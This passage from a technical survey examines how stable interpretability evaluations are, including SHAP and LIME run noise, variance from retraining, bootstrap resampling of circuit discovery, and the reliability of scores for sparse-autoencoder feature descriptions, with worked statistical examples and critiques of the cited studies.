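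Patel found KernelSHAP much steadier than LIME on census data. The rankings from two runs had a median correlation of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME, and LIME's attribution for age, as a share of the total, varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's. But KernelSHAP evaluated the model on 1,500 sets of features with 40 background records each, or 60,000 inputs, while LIME used 5,000. A twelvefold difference in sample size would by itself change a standard deviation by a factor of about 3.5, which may explain much of the gap. Patel also describes redrawing the sets of features but not the background records, which would leave out part of KernelSHAP's noise.

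Some instances have almost no run noise. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, ran LIME repeatedly on 1,000 instances from each of two datasets. For most instances, the feature rankings were either nearly identical in every run or clearly different. In a related test, about 69% of instances were nearly stable in a diabetes dataset, but only about 28% in an artificial one. An estimate of run noise from a handful of instances could therefore be far off.

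### Two seeds, and a yardstick for disagreement

Hwang and colleagues measured how much explanations change, not how much benchmark scores change. They used SHAP on four tabular datasets and five types of model. In one experiment they kept the trained model fixed and drew five different samples of 100 background records. In the other they kept the explainer's seed fixed and trained the model five times. The five runs in each experiment give ten pairs of explanations for each instance.

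On the two small datasets, German Credit (790 training records) and Diabetes (313), retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 36,000 each), rerunning the explainer changed them more. More training data may make retrained models more alike, but a sample of 100 background records is just as noisy when drawn from a larger dataset.

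This comparison does not divide the variance into exact shares. Hwang and colleagues did not combine every model seed with every explainer seed, so they cannot tell whether some models have noisier explanations than others. Their seeds also did not control which sets of features KernelSHAP sampled. This matters mainly for German Credit, which has 16 features and therefore 65,536 possible sets, of which the software used 1,024. The other datasets have few enough features for the software to use every set.

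To judge whether a disagreement is large, Hwang and colleagues compare it with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations. For rankings, they use the Mallows model, which generates rankings by shuffling a shared one. The probability of a shuffled ranking that reverses m pairs of features is proportional to q^m, so q = 0 means no shuffling and values near 1 give an almost random order. They try values of q from 0.3 to 0.5 and use the lowest average disagreement as the threshold. For attribution values, they use a Dirichlet distribution to split a fixed total randomly among the features, then measure the distance between two such splits.

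With FT-Transformer, a neural network, the top three features differed between two runs by more than the threshold in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The distance between attributions exceeded its own threshold in about 0% of them. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the usual distance measure can hide instability.

But the distance threshold is much harder to exceed than the top-three threshold. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, while the explanations were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations that used all the training records as background. Runs would have to differ by far more than that to exceed the threshold. The top-three threshold is below the smallest possible change, so replacing a single feature exceeds it. The 49% figure for Give Me Some Credit is therefore how often two runs had different top threes,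 and it does not depend on the random model.

The top feature differed between runs in 42.9% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit, but in only 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. Many attributions on Give Me Some Credit are small, so a little noise can reorder them. The rejected applicant in the first section, whose two explanations had no top feature in common, is an extreme case. The median German Credit applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs, while this applicant had none.

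Larger background samples make the top three features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 records reduced the share of comparisons in which the top three differed from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records reduced it to about zero, because the software then used every record and every set of features instead of sampling them. On German Credit, the top three still differed in 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks with the full background, because the software was still sampling sets of features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on two datasets.

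### One hundred equally accurate text classifiers

In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert isolated the effect of retraining by using an explainer with no random step, which traces a language model's output back through its layers to give each word a relevance score. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times with different seeds to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all 100 put in the same class.

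Bogaert and colleagues also measured explanations rather than benchmark scores, comparing each model's explanation with the average explanation of other models. The result depended on how much of the network they trained. They trained only the final classifying layers of CamemBERT in 100 models and all the layers in another 100. For a 51-word text, they listed the seven most relevant words according to each model. The lists from the partly trained models contained only 10 different words in total, while those from the fully trained models contained most of the words in the text.

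The published comparison covers one short text and one long one, so the sample size for a claim about French news articles in general is two. With 100 models, the average correlation for each text has a narrow confidence interval, but that interval does not show what the correlation would be for other texts.

### Why correlated features change places

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ranked each model's features by the average size of their SHAP values over the test cases. They trained 50 boosted decision tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. For such models the software can calculate SHAP values without sampling, so the explainer adds no run noise. They called a pair of features unstable if its flip rate, the share of the time that retraining reversed its order, was above 10%. The flip rate can't exceed 50%.

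102 pairs (23%) were unstable when all 50 models had the same training data and test set, and this rose to 162 pairs (37%) when each seed also split the data differently.

Caraker and colleagues divide 102 by 162 and attribute about 63% of the instability to the models and the rest to the changing test set. But this ratio of unstable-pair counts doesn't measure the share of variance. Let Δ be the gap between two features' average importance, and σ the standard deviation of this gap over retrained models. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the flip rate exceeds 10% when Δ is below 1.28σ. Suppose that splitting the data differently doubles the variance of every gap, so that retraining accounts for half of it. The cutoff rises to 1.81σ, and the new unstable pairs are those whose gaps lie between 1.28σ and 1.81σ. Retraining still accounts for half the variance, but the ratio of counts is 100% if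 no pairs lie in that range, 71% if the gaps are spread evenly, and close to zero if nearly all the unstable pairs lie there.

If the gaps were evenly spread, a ratio of 63% would mean that the models account for about 40% of the variance. The test set could not account for all of the rest, because splitting the data differently also changes the training set.

Many of the reversals involve collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and retraining reversed their order 48% of the time. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The first tree can use either perimeter or area, and random sampling of the training rows can decide which one it uses. If it uses perimeter, area has little left to contribute, so perimeter looks more important. Mean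 area and mean concave points are also correlated, at 0.82, but their order changed only 2% of the time because one is clearly more important.

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of collinear features can at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties). If one model relies more on perimeter and an equally good one relies more on area, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of the models, unless it ties the two features.

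One proposed remedy is to average the importance scores over many models. For perimeter and area, this reduced the flip rate from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25 models, and to zero with averages of 50. All the averages came from the same 50 models, so every average of 50 is identical and the zero is uninformative. By the formula proposed with this remedy, reducing the flip rate to 5% would take about 160 models.

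They also compared retraining with explainer noise, using neural networks and KernelSHAP. Rerunning KernelSHAP 20 times on one network made 11% of pairs unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200. Retraining the network 20 times made 87% unstable. These results agree with what Hwang and colleagues found on small datasets, but they probably understate the explainer noise in a single patient's explanation, because averaging over test cases removes much of that noise but can't remove differences between networks.

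### A change after retraining may be correct

If one network relies on perimeter and another on area, a good explainer should give them different explanations. Caraker and colleagues say that their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly calculates the Shapley values of each model. Hwang and colleagues also accept that differences between retrained models may reflect real differences in how the models behave. An explainer that ignored the network and always gave the same ranking would be perfectly stable under retraining but useless.

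Differences between the explanations of retrained models matter for some questions but not others. A lender who has to explain why a particular model rejected an applicant needs an explanation of that model, even if a retrained one would have relied on different features. A doctor who wants to know which measurements matter for cancer can't rely on one model, because another equally accurate model might point to a different measurement. Variation from rerunning the explainer on the same model is a problem for both, because it makes the explanation of even a single model uncertain.

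Retraining does not always change explanations much. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trained a deep network 100 times, with different seeds, on each of 100 splits of the data. The networks' LIME explanations formed a single cluster on every split. With SHAP, a second cluster appeared on 79 splits, but it contained only about three of the 100 networks on average.

None of these studies shows how much a benchmark ranking of explainers changes when the model is retrained. Measuring this would require scoring two explainers on each of several retrained networks and checking how much the difference between their scores varies. That difference could stay stable even if the networks rely on different features, because explainer A may describe each network slightly better than explainer B does.

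### When run noise averages out of a benchmark score

Run noise averages out over instances only if each instance gets its own random draws. If all instances share a draw, the amount that remains depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two instances. Run noise then adds

σ²_run × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

to the variance of the average over n instances. As n grows, this approaches r × σ²_run instead of zero. The table shows the standard error from run noise alone, using the earlier made-up value of 0.02 for σ²_run.

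| Instances | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard error larger than the 0.03 difference between explainers A and B in the earlier example. With KernelSHAP, drawing new background records for each instance avoids the correlation. Otherwise the researcher has to repeat the whole benchmark with several samples and measure how much the total score varies.

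However, sharing random draws between the conditions being compared helps. Patel tested whether grouping ages into bins changes the explanations, and used the same random draws for each person before and after binning. LIME's rankings before and after had a median correlation of at least 0.986, higher than the 0.944 between two runs on the original data with different seeds. The correlation was higher because the shared draws cancelled much of the run noise, just as pairing cancels the difficulty of an instance, and not because binning made LIME steadier. Patel used different draws for different people, so the remaining noise could still average out over the 120 people.

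Noise can make explanations worse, and averaging their scores does not correct for this. Explainer A ranked the loan applicant's facts as savings, loan amount, duration, age, and had a deletion score of 0.375 before rounding. If a noisy run swaps the first two facts, the score worsens to 0.425. If this happens in half of all runs, the average over many runs or many similar applicants approaches 0.40, not 0.375. The benchmark result therefore applies to explainer A with a particular number of samples, and using more samples might improve its rank.

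### A verdict that changed with the next draw

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, measured how benchmark scores vary for training-data attribution methods, which explain a model's behaviour by pointing to the training examples that caused it. Nautiyal trained a small language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Extra rewards taught the model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, so the cause of the behaviour was known.

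One method compares the direction of each response's gradient (the change in the model that training on the response would cause) with the direction that produces the made-up answer. Another uses only the gradient's size. The score is the probability that a response with the planted behaviour ranks above one without it from the same group, so 0.5 is chance. Nautiyal trained the model with three seeds and adjusted the scores for each response's fluency. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

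| Training seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Someone who trained only one model would have concluded that gradient direction does better than chance if they used seed 1, but not if they used seed 0. When Nautiyal generated new responses from the seed-1 model, the score for gradient direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, and its interval now included 0.5.

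Nautiyal concludes that the intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling a single set of responses. The fresh set of responses is weak evidence for this. The first interval implies a standard error of about 0.039. If the second score is equally precise, the two scores differ by about 1.8 standard errors of the difference. Even if the intervals were correct, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. If the true score were 0.57, one set of responses could easily give a significant result and the next a nonsignificant one.

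The differences between training seeds are less likely to be due to chance in the draw. The scores for gradient size with seeds 1 and 2 are nearly four standard errors apart. The three models also gave the planted answer at different rates, to 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts, so part of the variation in the scores may reflect what each model had learned.

The paired differences are the relevant numbers for ranking the two methods. Gradient direction scored 0.240 lower than gradient size with seed 0, 0.100 higher with seed 1 and 0.108 lower with seed 2. The average difference is −0.083, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.43 because there were only three training runs. Generating more responses from the same three models would hardly narrow the interval.

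## Resampling the data behind circuit discovery

The circuit a researcher finds for a task depends on the prompts used in the search. A different sample of prompts often gives a circuit with quite different edges, even when both circuits reproduce the model's answers about equally well.

### A circuit is an estimate

Circuit discovery averages each edge's effect on the output over many prompt pairs and keeps the edges with the largest effects. Méloux and colleagues treat this as statistical estimation. The average over one set of prompt pairs estimates the edge's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind, so it has a standard error, as a benchmark score does. The resulting circuit shows only which edges were kept, not how close each edge was to the cutoff.

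Suppose a search keeps the three edges with the highest averages. For each edge, the effects on single prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error with 100 prompts is 0.03. Two samples of 100 prompts might give these made-up averages:

| Edge | Average, first sample | Average, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.32 |
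| E | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The first circuit consists of A, B and C, and the second of A, B and D. A third of the circuit has changed even though no average differs by more than 0.05 between the samples, an ordinary amount of noise here.

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. For example, two circuits with three edges each that share two have an index of 2/4 = 0.5. Any two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two thirds of their edges. In small circuits, a single edge changes the index a lot. If two circuits have seven edges each and share six, the index is 6/8 = 0.75.

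Ranking two similar edges correctly can take a very large sample, as with LIME's feature rankings. Suppose the true averages of C and D are 0.31 and 0.30 and their errors are independent. With 100 prompts, D would rank above C about 41% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 4,900 prompts.

### One hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name, Mary. In subject–verb agreement, it chooses a singular or plural verb. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence with a year later than one already given.

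They first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts. Computing the exact effects takes two runs of the model for each edge on each prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts need about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the effects much faster by multiplying the change in an edge's signal by the gradient of the output.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean, while with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Some of the variation is real, because an edge matters more for some prompts than for others, and EAP adds noise. But these figures describe single prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the mean. That is enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one, but not to rank two similar edges.

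To see how this affects the circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and model and repeated the entire search on each. Rescoring a finished circuit on resampled data would have missed how the selected edges vary from one search to the next. They used EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the normal input. Circuit error is again the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

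| Task | Model | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error | Standard deviation of circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Greater-Than | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| IOI | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
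| Subject–verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama, instruction-trained | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement is weak evidence of stability, because that circuit has only one edge. Excluding this result lowers the average Jaccard index from 0.56 to 0.50. No other combination of model and task reaches 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

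The circuit error varies much less. On Greater-Than, two Llama circuits typically share only half to 60% of their edges, but the error stays close to 0.21. The error can also be steady when the circuits reproduce the model poorly. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits overlap fairly well and have a steady error, but they give a different answer from the full model on at least three quarters of the prompts.

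Méloux and colleagues take the bootstrap's high average error of 0.44 as a sign that the circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But resampling does not seem to cause this error. On fixed data with the same search settings, the instruction-trained Llama model had the same errors as its bootstrap averages, 0.69 on IOI and 0.75 on subject–verb agreement.

Newly generated datasets gave more similar circuits than the bootstrap did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.79. In theory, new samples of the same size from the same source should differ about as much as bootstrap samples do, so the new datasets were probably larger or different in content. On the new IOI datasets, for example, the two Llama models' circuits had errors of only 0.15 and 0.22.

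### A steadier way to score edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes when new prompts are drawn from the same source, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much one circuit's score varies across prompts.

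They try to reduce the first kind with a new scoring method, CEAP (conductance-based EAP). EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the products. The two methods differ when the signal changes unevenly, as in this counterexample from Wu and colleagues, where the output is the sum of two edges' contributions.

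| Step | Change in edge 1's signal | Gradient for edge 1 | Change in edge 2's signal | Gradient for edge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Edge 1 adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67 to the output, and edge 2 adds 1. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives edge 2 the correct score of 1, but gives edge 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and so ranks it first. Most of edge 1's change happens in the second step, when it has no effect on the output. (The paper's EAP-IG scores are three times as large, which leaves their order the same.)

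Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when their contributions simply add up. The proof does not show that CEAP's rankings vary less between samples, so they tested this on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four sets of 1,000 and compared the resulting circuits, separately for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The size of the gain depended on the model, template and number of edges, and the paper shows it as curves, with no overall figure.

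CEAP did not consistently improve the circuits' scores. On GPT-2 XL, it needed fewer edges to match the model on nearly all the subject–verb templates, but the results on IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Higher overlap alone doesn't show that a method is better, since a method that returned the same circuit for every task would have perfect overlap.

### What resampling a narrow set of prompts can't reveal

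Variance from rephrasing prompts has a different cause. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, using several sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template for the IOI task and in Pythia-160M.

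One test used the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". On the teachers prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the incorrect ones. With that prompt's own circuit, the correct forms still led by 0.07, but with the senators circuit, the incorrect forms led by 0.22. The reverse transfer worked better, with the correct forms leading by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model. A single pair of prompts shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often.

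A bootstrap can only redraw prompts the researcher already has. The Greater-Than prompts in this study all have the form "The [noun] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13". Resampling them changes the mix of nouns and years but not the sentence template. The circuits found in different resamples could therefore overlap almost perfectly and still fail on "The war began in 1345 and ended in 13".

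The IOI prompts come from 14 templates, half of which differ from the other half only in the order of the two names. If an edge's effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, an average over 1,000 prompts spread evenly over the templates is about as precise as one over 28 independent prompts. Adding more prompts from the same templates would hardly improve the precision. A bootstrap that redraws single prompts treats them as independent, so in this example its standard error is about six times too small for a claim about IOI sentences in general. Redrawing whole templates would be more realistic, although 14 is a small number to resample.

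Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased datasets were fairly similar, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. That seems to conflict with these results, but each of their circuits came from an average over a whole dataset, which can hide differences between prompts. They also did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts.

In one version of its abstract, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that finding a circuit that explains a whole task is impossible, while in another it says that this may be challenging. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the template comparisons cover only small models and a limited set of templates. The paper also tested models trained so that most weights are zero, because such training makes circuits smaller and might merge the circuits for different templates. The circuits still differed between templates.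 In a coding task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.31, compared with 0.37 in a similar ordinary model.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

Even a good circuit can have a terrible score on some prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|

where the effect is how much the preference for the correct answer rises from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Zero is best. The following made-up prompts show what happens when the model's effect is small.

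| Prompt | Model's effect | Circuit's effect | Difference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | −0.040 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.042 | +0.040 | 20 |

The circuit is wrong by the same amount on both prompts, but the second score is 200 times worse because the formula divides by a number close to zero. In GPT-2 small, one prompt had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually occurred where the model's effect was tiny, and concluded that this variation is mostly harmless. The variation is made worse because importance is spread over more edges when the model's effect is small, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

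A benchmark's score therefore depends heavily on how it averages over prompts. The mean unfaithfulness of the two prompts is about 10, nearly all of it from the second prompt. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with small effects less weight. In this example the errors have opposite signs and cancel out, so both sums are 0.402, the unfaithfulness is zero, and the circuit looks perfect. The average size of the error, 0.04, describes this circuit better than either score.

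### Dropping edges whose sign changes

Resampling can also be part of the search for a circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used it in a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which scores circuit discovery methods. They scored the edges on ten samples of the data. An edge's score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders it, and the sign of some edges' scores changed between samples. Excluding edges with average scores very close to zero, this happened to 9.1% of edges for GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

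Estimated effects often change sign between samples, even for edges with a real effect. If an edge's true average is two standard errors above zero, at least one of ten independent samples will give a negative average about 21% of the time.

Their filter scores every edge on ten bootstrap datasets and computes a confidence interval, the mean ± 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten scores. It keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold. But each score is already an average over a dataset, so σ itself estimates the standard error. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. With 1,000 bootstrap datasets, the interval would be over 30 times too narrow, making the edges look more certain even though the extra resamples add no data.

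MIB plots how much of the model's effect a circuit reproduces against the circuit's size, and derives two scores from the curve. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, the value for a circuit that exactly matches the model, so lower is better. On the validation data, the filter alone improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task, but made CMD worse in four of them. A circuit can score higher on CPR by doing the task better than the model does, so a better CPR need not mean a closer match.

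The competition entry combined the filter with a new procedure for choosing edges. On the test data, it beat the standard method's CPR in four of the six combinations. The average gain was 0.02, compared with 0.15 on the validation data that Nikankin and colleagues had used to choose the combination. The winner's curse would produce this kind of drop. With only six combinations and no published spread for the scores, the test results are weak evidence that the filter helps.

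### How much the analyst's choices matter

Even with fixed data, the circuit depends on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task and obtained 330 circuits. Together, they used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, but only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes reporting how often each edge appears, so that readers can see which edges depend on the cut-off.

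*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) made a much larger comparison for GPT-2 small on IOI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale asked whether two analysts using the same model and software, but different defensible settings, would file the same statement. The plan covered 18,480 combinations of seven choices, including how to score edges, what to replace their signals with, how to evaluate the circuit and which prompts to sample. One scoring option crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a statement.

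A fixed rule assigned each circuit one of nine statements, based on its size and whether most of it lies in the early, middle or late layers. The most common statement described a large circuit in the early layers and accounted for 41% of the combinations. The second most common described a small circuit in the late layers and accounted for 28%.

The flip rate of 0.73 means that 73% of all pairs of combinations gave two different statements. It does not mean that 73% of the statements were wrong, or that repeating the analysis changes a statement 73% of the time. If six of ten analysts reached one conclusion and four reached another, 24 of the 45 pairs of analysts would disagree, a flip rate of 0.53.

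Much of the 0.73 flip rate comes from differences in circuit size. If the statement mentions only the layers, and we compare only circuits of the same size, the rate falls to 0.27. Size also explains much of the low overlap between the circuits, whose median Jaccard index was 0.04. About 18% of the pairs compare a circuit of 10 edges with one of 10,000, so their index cannot exceed 0.001 even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

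Comparing only combinations that used the same random seed, which selects the prompts, lowered the flip rate by just 0.0009. But these combinations still differed in their other settings, which were enough to make most pairs disagree, so the small drop does not show that resampling is harmless. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require the flip rate for pairs that differ only in the seed.

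The grid shows that defensible choices can lead to contradictory statements about one model and one task. It doesn't measure how likely two real analysts are to disagree, because analysts don't choose settings evenly from a grid, and many probably keep the software's defaults. The threshold also skewed the mix of settings, so that one of the four evaluation metrics accounts for 52% of the combinations that passed, up from 25% in the plan. Mahale accepts that the confidence intervals apply only to this grid, but also calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software lacks some defensible options. That doesn't follow, because adding options that mostly gave the most common statement would lower the rate.

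### Different circuits with the same score

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark scores for circuits are as unreliable as the circuits themselves, as these results might suggest. The task was to repeat a word from earlier in a sequence. They used five Pythia models and the search method ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes each one that barely affects the output. For each model they made five sets of prompts, four that differed in word frequency and one with a natural mix, and ran the search three times on each set, with a fresh sample each time.

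In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits found from the same kind of prompt. But the circuits worked about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample's prompts was between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on its own sample's prompts.

A network often has several routes for the same information. If either of two edges is enough, the search may keep one in the first sample and the other in the second. Listing only the edges common to all circuits then leaves out both, although one is needed. In the largest model, the edges common to all five kinds of prompt reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but those found for at least three of the five recovered almost all of it.

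Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. On IOI, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits therefore seemed to succeed on different examples. (If circuits with different seeds faced different prompts, their agreement could not exceed chance, which would pull kappa towards zero.)

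In the four larger models that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, two circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. That agreement alone does not show that the circuits share a mechanism, because circuits with independent mistakes would agree about as often. The average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits with independent mistakes would agree on 79% of examples if both were 88% accurate and on 92% if both were 96% accurate. Better evidence for a shared mechanism comes from exchanging internal signals between runs on common and rare words. In the larger models, the output followed the exchanged signal at least 94% of the time.

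An average score can be reliable even if the circuits fail on different examples. A steady average is enough to support a claim that a method finds circuits with 90% accuracy, but not a claim that a particular edge is part of the mechanism. For that, the edge must keep appearing across resamples, or a direct test must show what happens without it.

The score can still be systematically wrong. Some evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all kinds of prompt in the largest model, this raised the accuracy from about 0.12 to 0.97. Resampling the prompts would not reveal this error, because the extra edges would raise the accuracy in every resample.

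Search methods can also be ranked clearly even when the circuits they find are unstable. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG at equal circuit sizes. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits had accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, and EAP-IG's had 0.02 to 0.15. Ordinary resampling noise is unlikely to reverse a gap that large on this task. The differences in the MIB competition were often much smaller. For GPT-2 on IOI, Nikankin and colleagues improved CMD from 0.0308 to 0.0294 with another variant of their method. We can't tell whether that gain is real without knowing how much the paired difference varies across resampled data.

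## How stable the scores of feature descriptions and sparse autoencoders are

Automated interpretability tries to describe what the parts of a model respond to, which circuit discovery doesn't show. One language model, the explainer, writes the descriptions, and another, the scorer, tests them. The score of a single description often changes a great deal when the test texts change. Averages over hundreds of features can be much steadier, but only if the features don't share the same errors.

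### How a feature gets a score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns x, a layer's activity on one token, into the longer list of features, h, and then rebuilds x from h. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, which is the squared error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the total size of h. The penalty keeps most entries of h at zero.

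Other SAE architectures change this method. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE is trained so that shorter portions of the list can also rebuild x on their own.

Four scores are common for descriptions:

| Score | What the scorer does | How the answers become a score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires | Correlation between predicted and actual activity |
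| Detection | Decides whether the feature fires in a text | AUC |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description | AUC |
| Purity | Rates how clearly a text expresses the described concept | Average precision |

With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of activating texts that the scorer labels correctly and the share of other texts that it labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. For average precision, we sort the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that expresses the concept, we calculate the share of texts up to and including that one that express it, and then average these shares. If only the first and third texts express the concept, the score is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

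The score of a single feature comes from very few texts. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten activating and ten non-activating texts for detection, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each description by the share of texts that the scorer classifies correctly. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEBench uses 14 texts by default: two with the strongest activations, ten sampled with a preference for strong activations, and two random ones. If the scorer classifies 84% of all such texts correctly, a score from 14 independent texts has a standard error of about 0.10.

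### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It measures agreement between repeated scores, roughly as Krippendorff's alpha did for rankings. Suppose we score three features on one random draw of texts and then again on another. The table shows two made-up outcomes for the second draw.

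| Feature | First draw | Second draw, small random errors | Second draw, every score 0.8 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| ICC with the first draw | | 0.96 | −0.28 |

For two draws, the simplest version of the ICC is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

where B is twice the variance of the features' average scores and W is the average variance within a feature. With small random errors, B is 0.155 and W is 0.003, so the ICC is 0.96. When every score drops by 0.8, B is 0.18 and W is 0.32, so the ICC is −0.28.

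The estimated ICC can be negative, even though a true share of variance can't be. This happens when the features' averages differ by less than we would expect from the variation within features. It can happen by chance if the true ICC is near zero, or because all the features' scores shift together between draws, as in the last column, where the two draws rank the features identically.

### What changes a description's score

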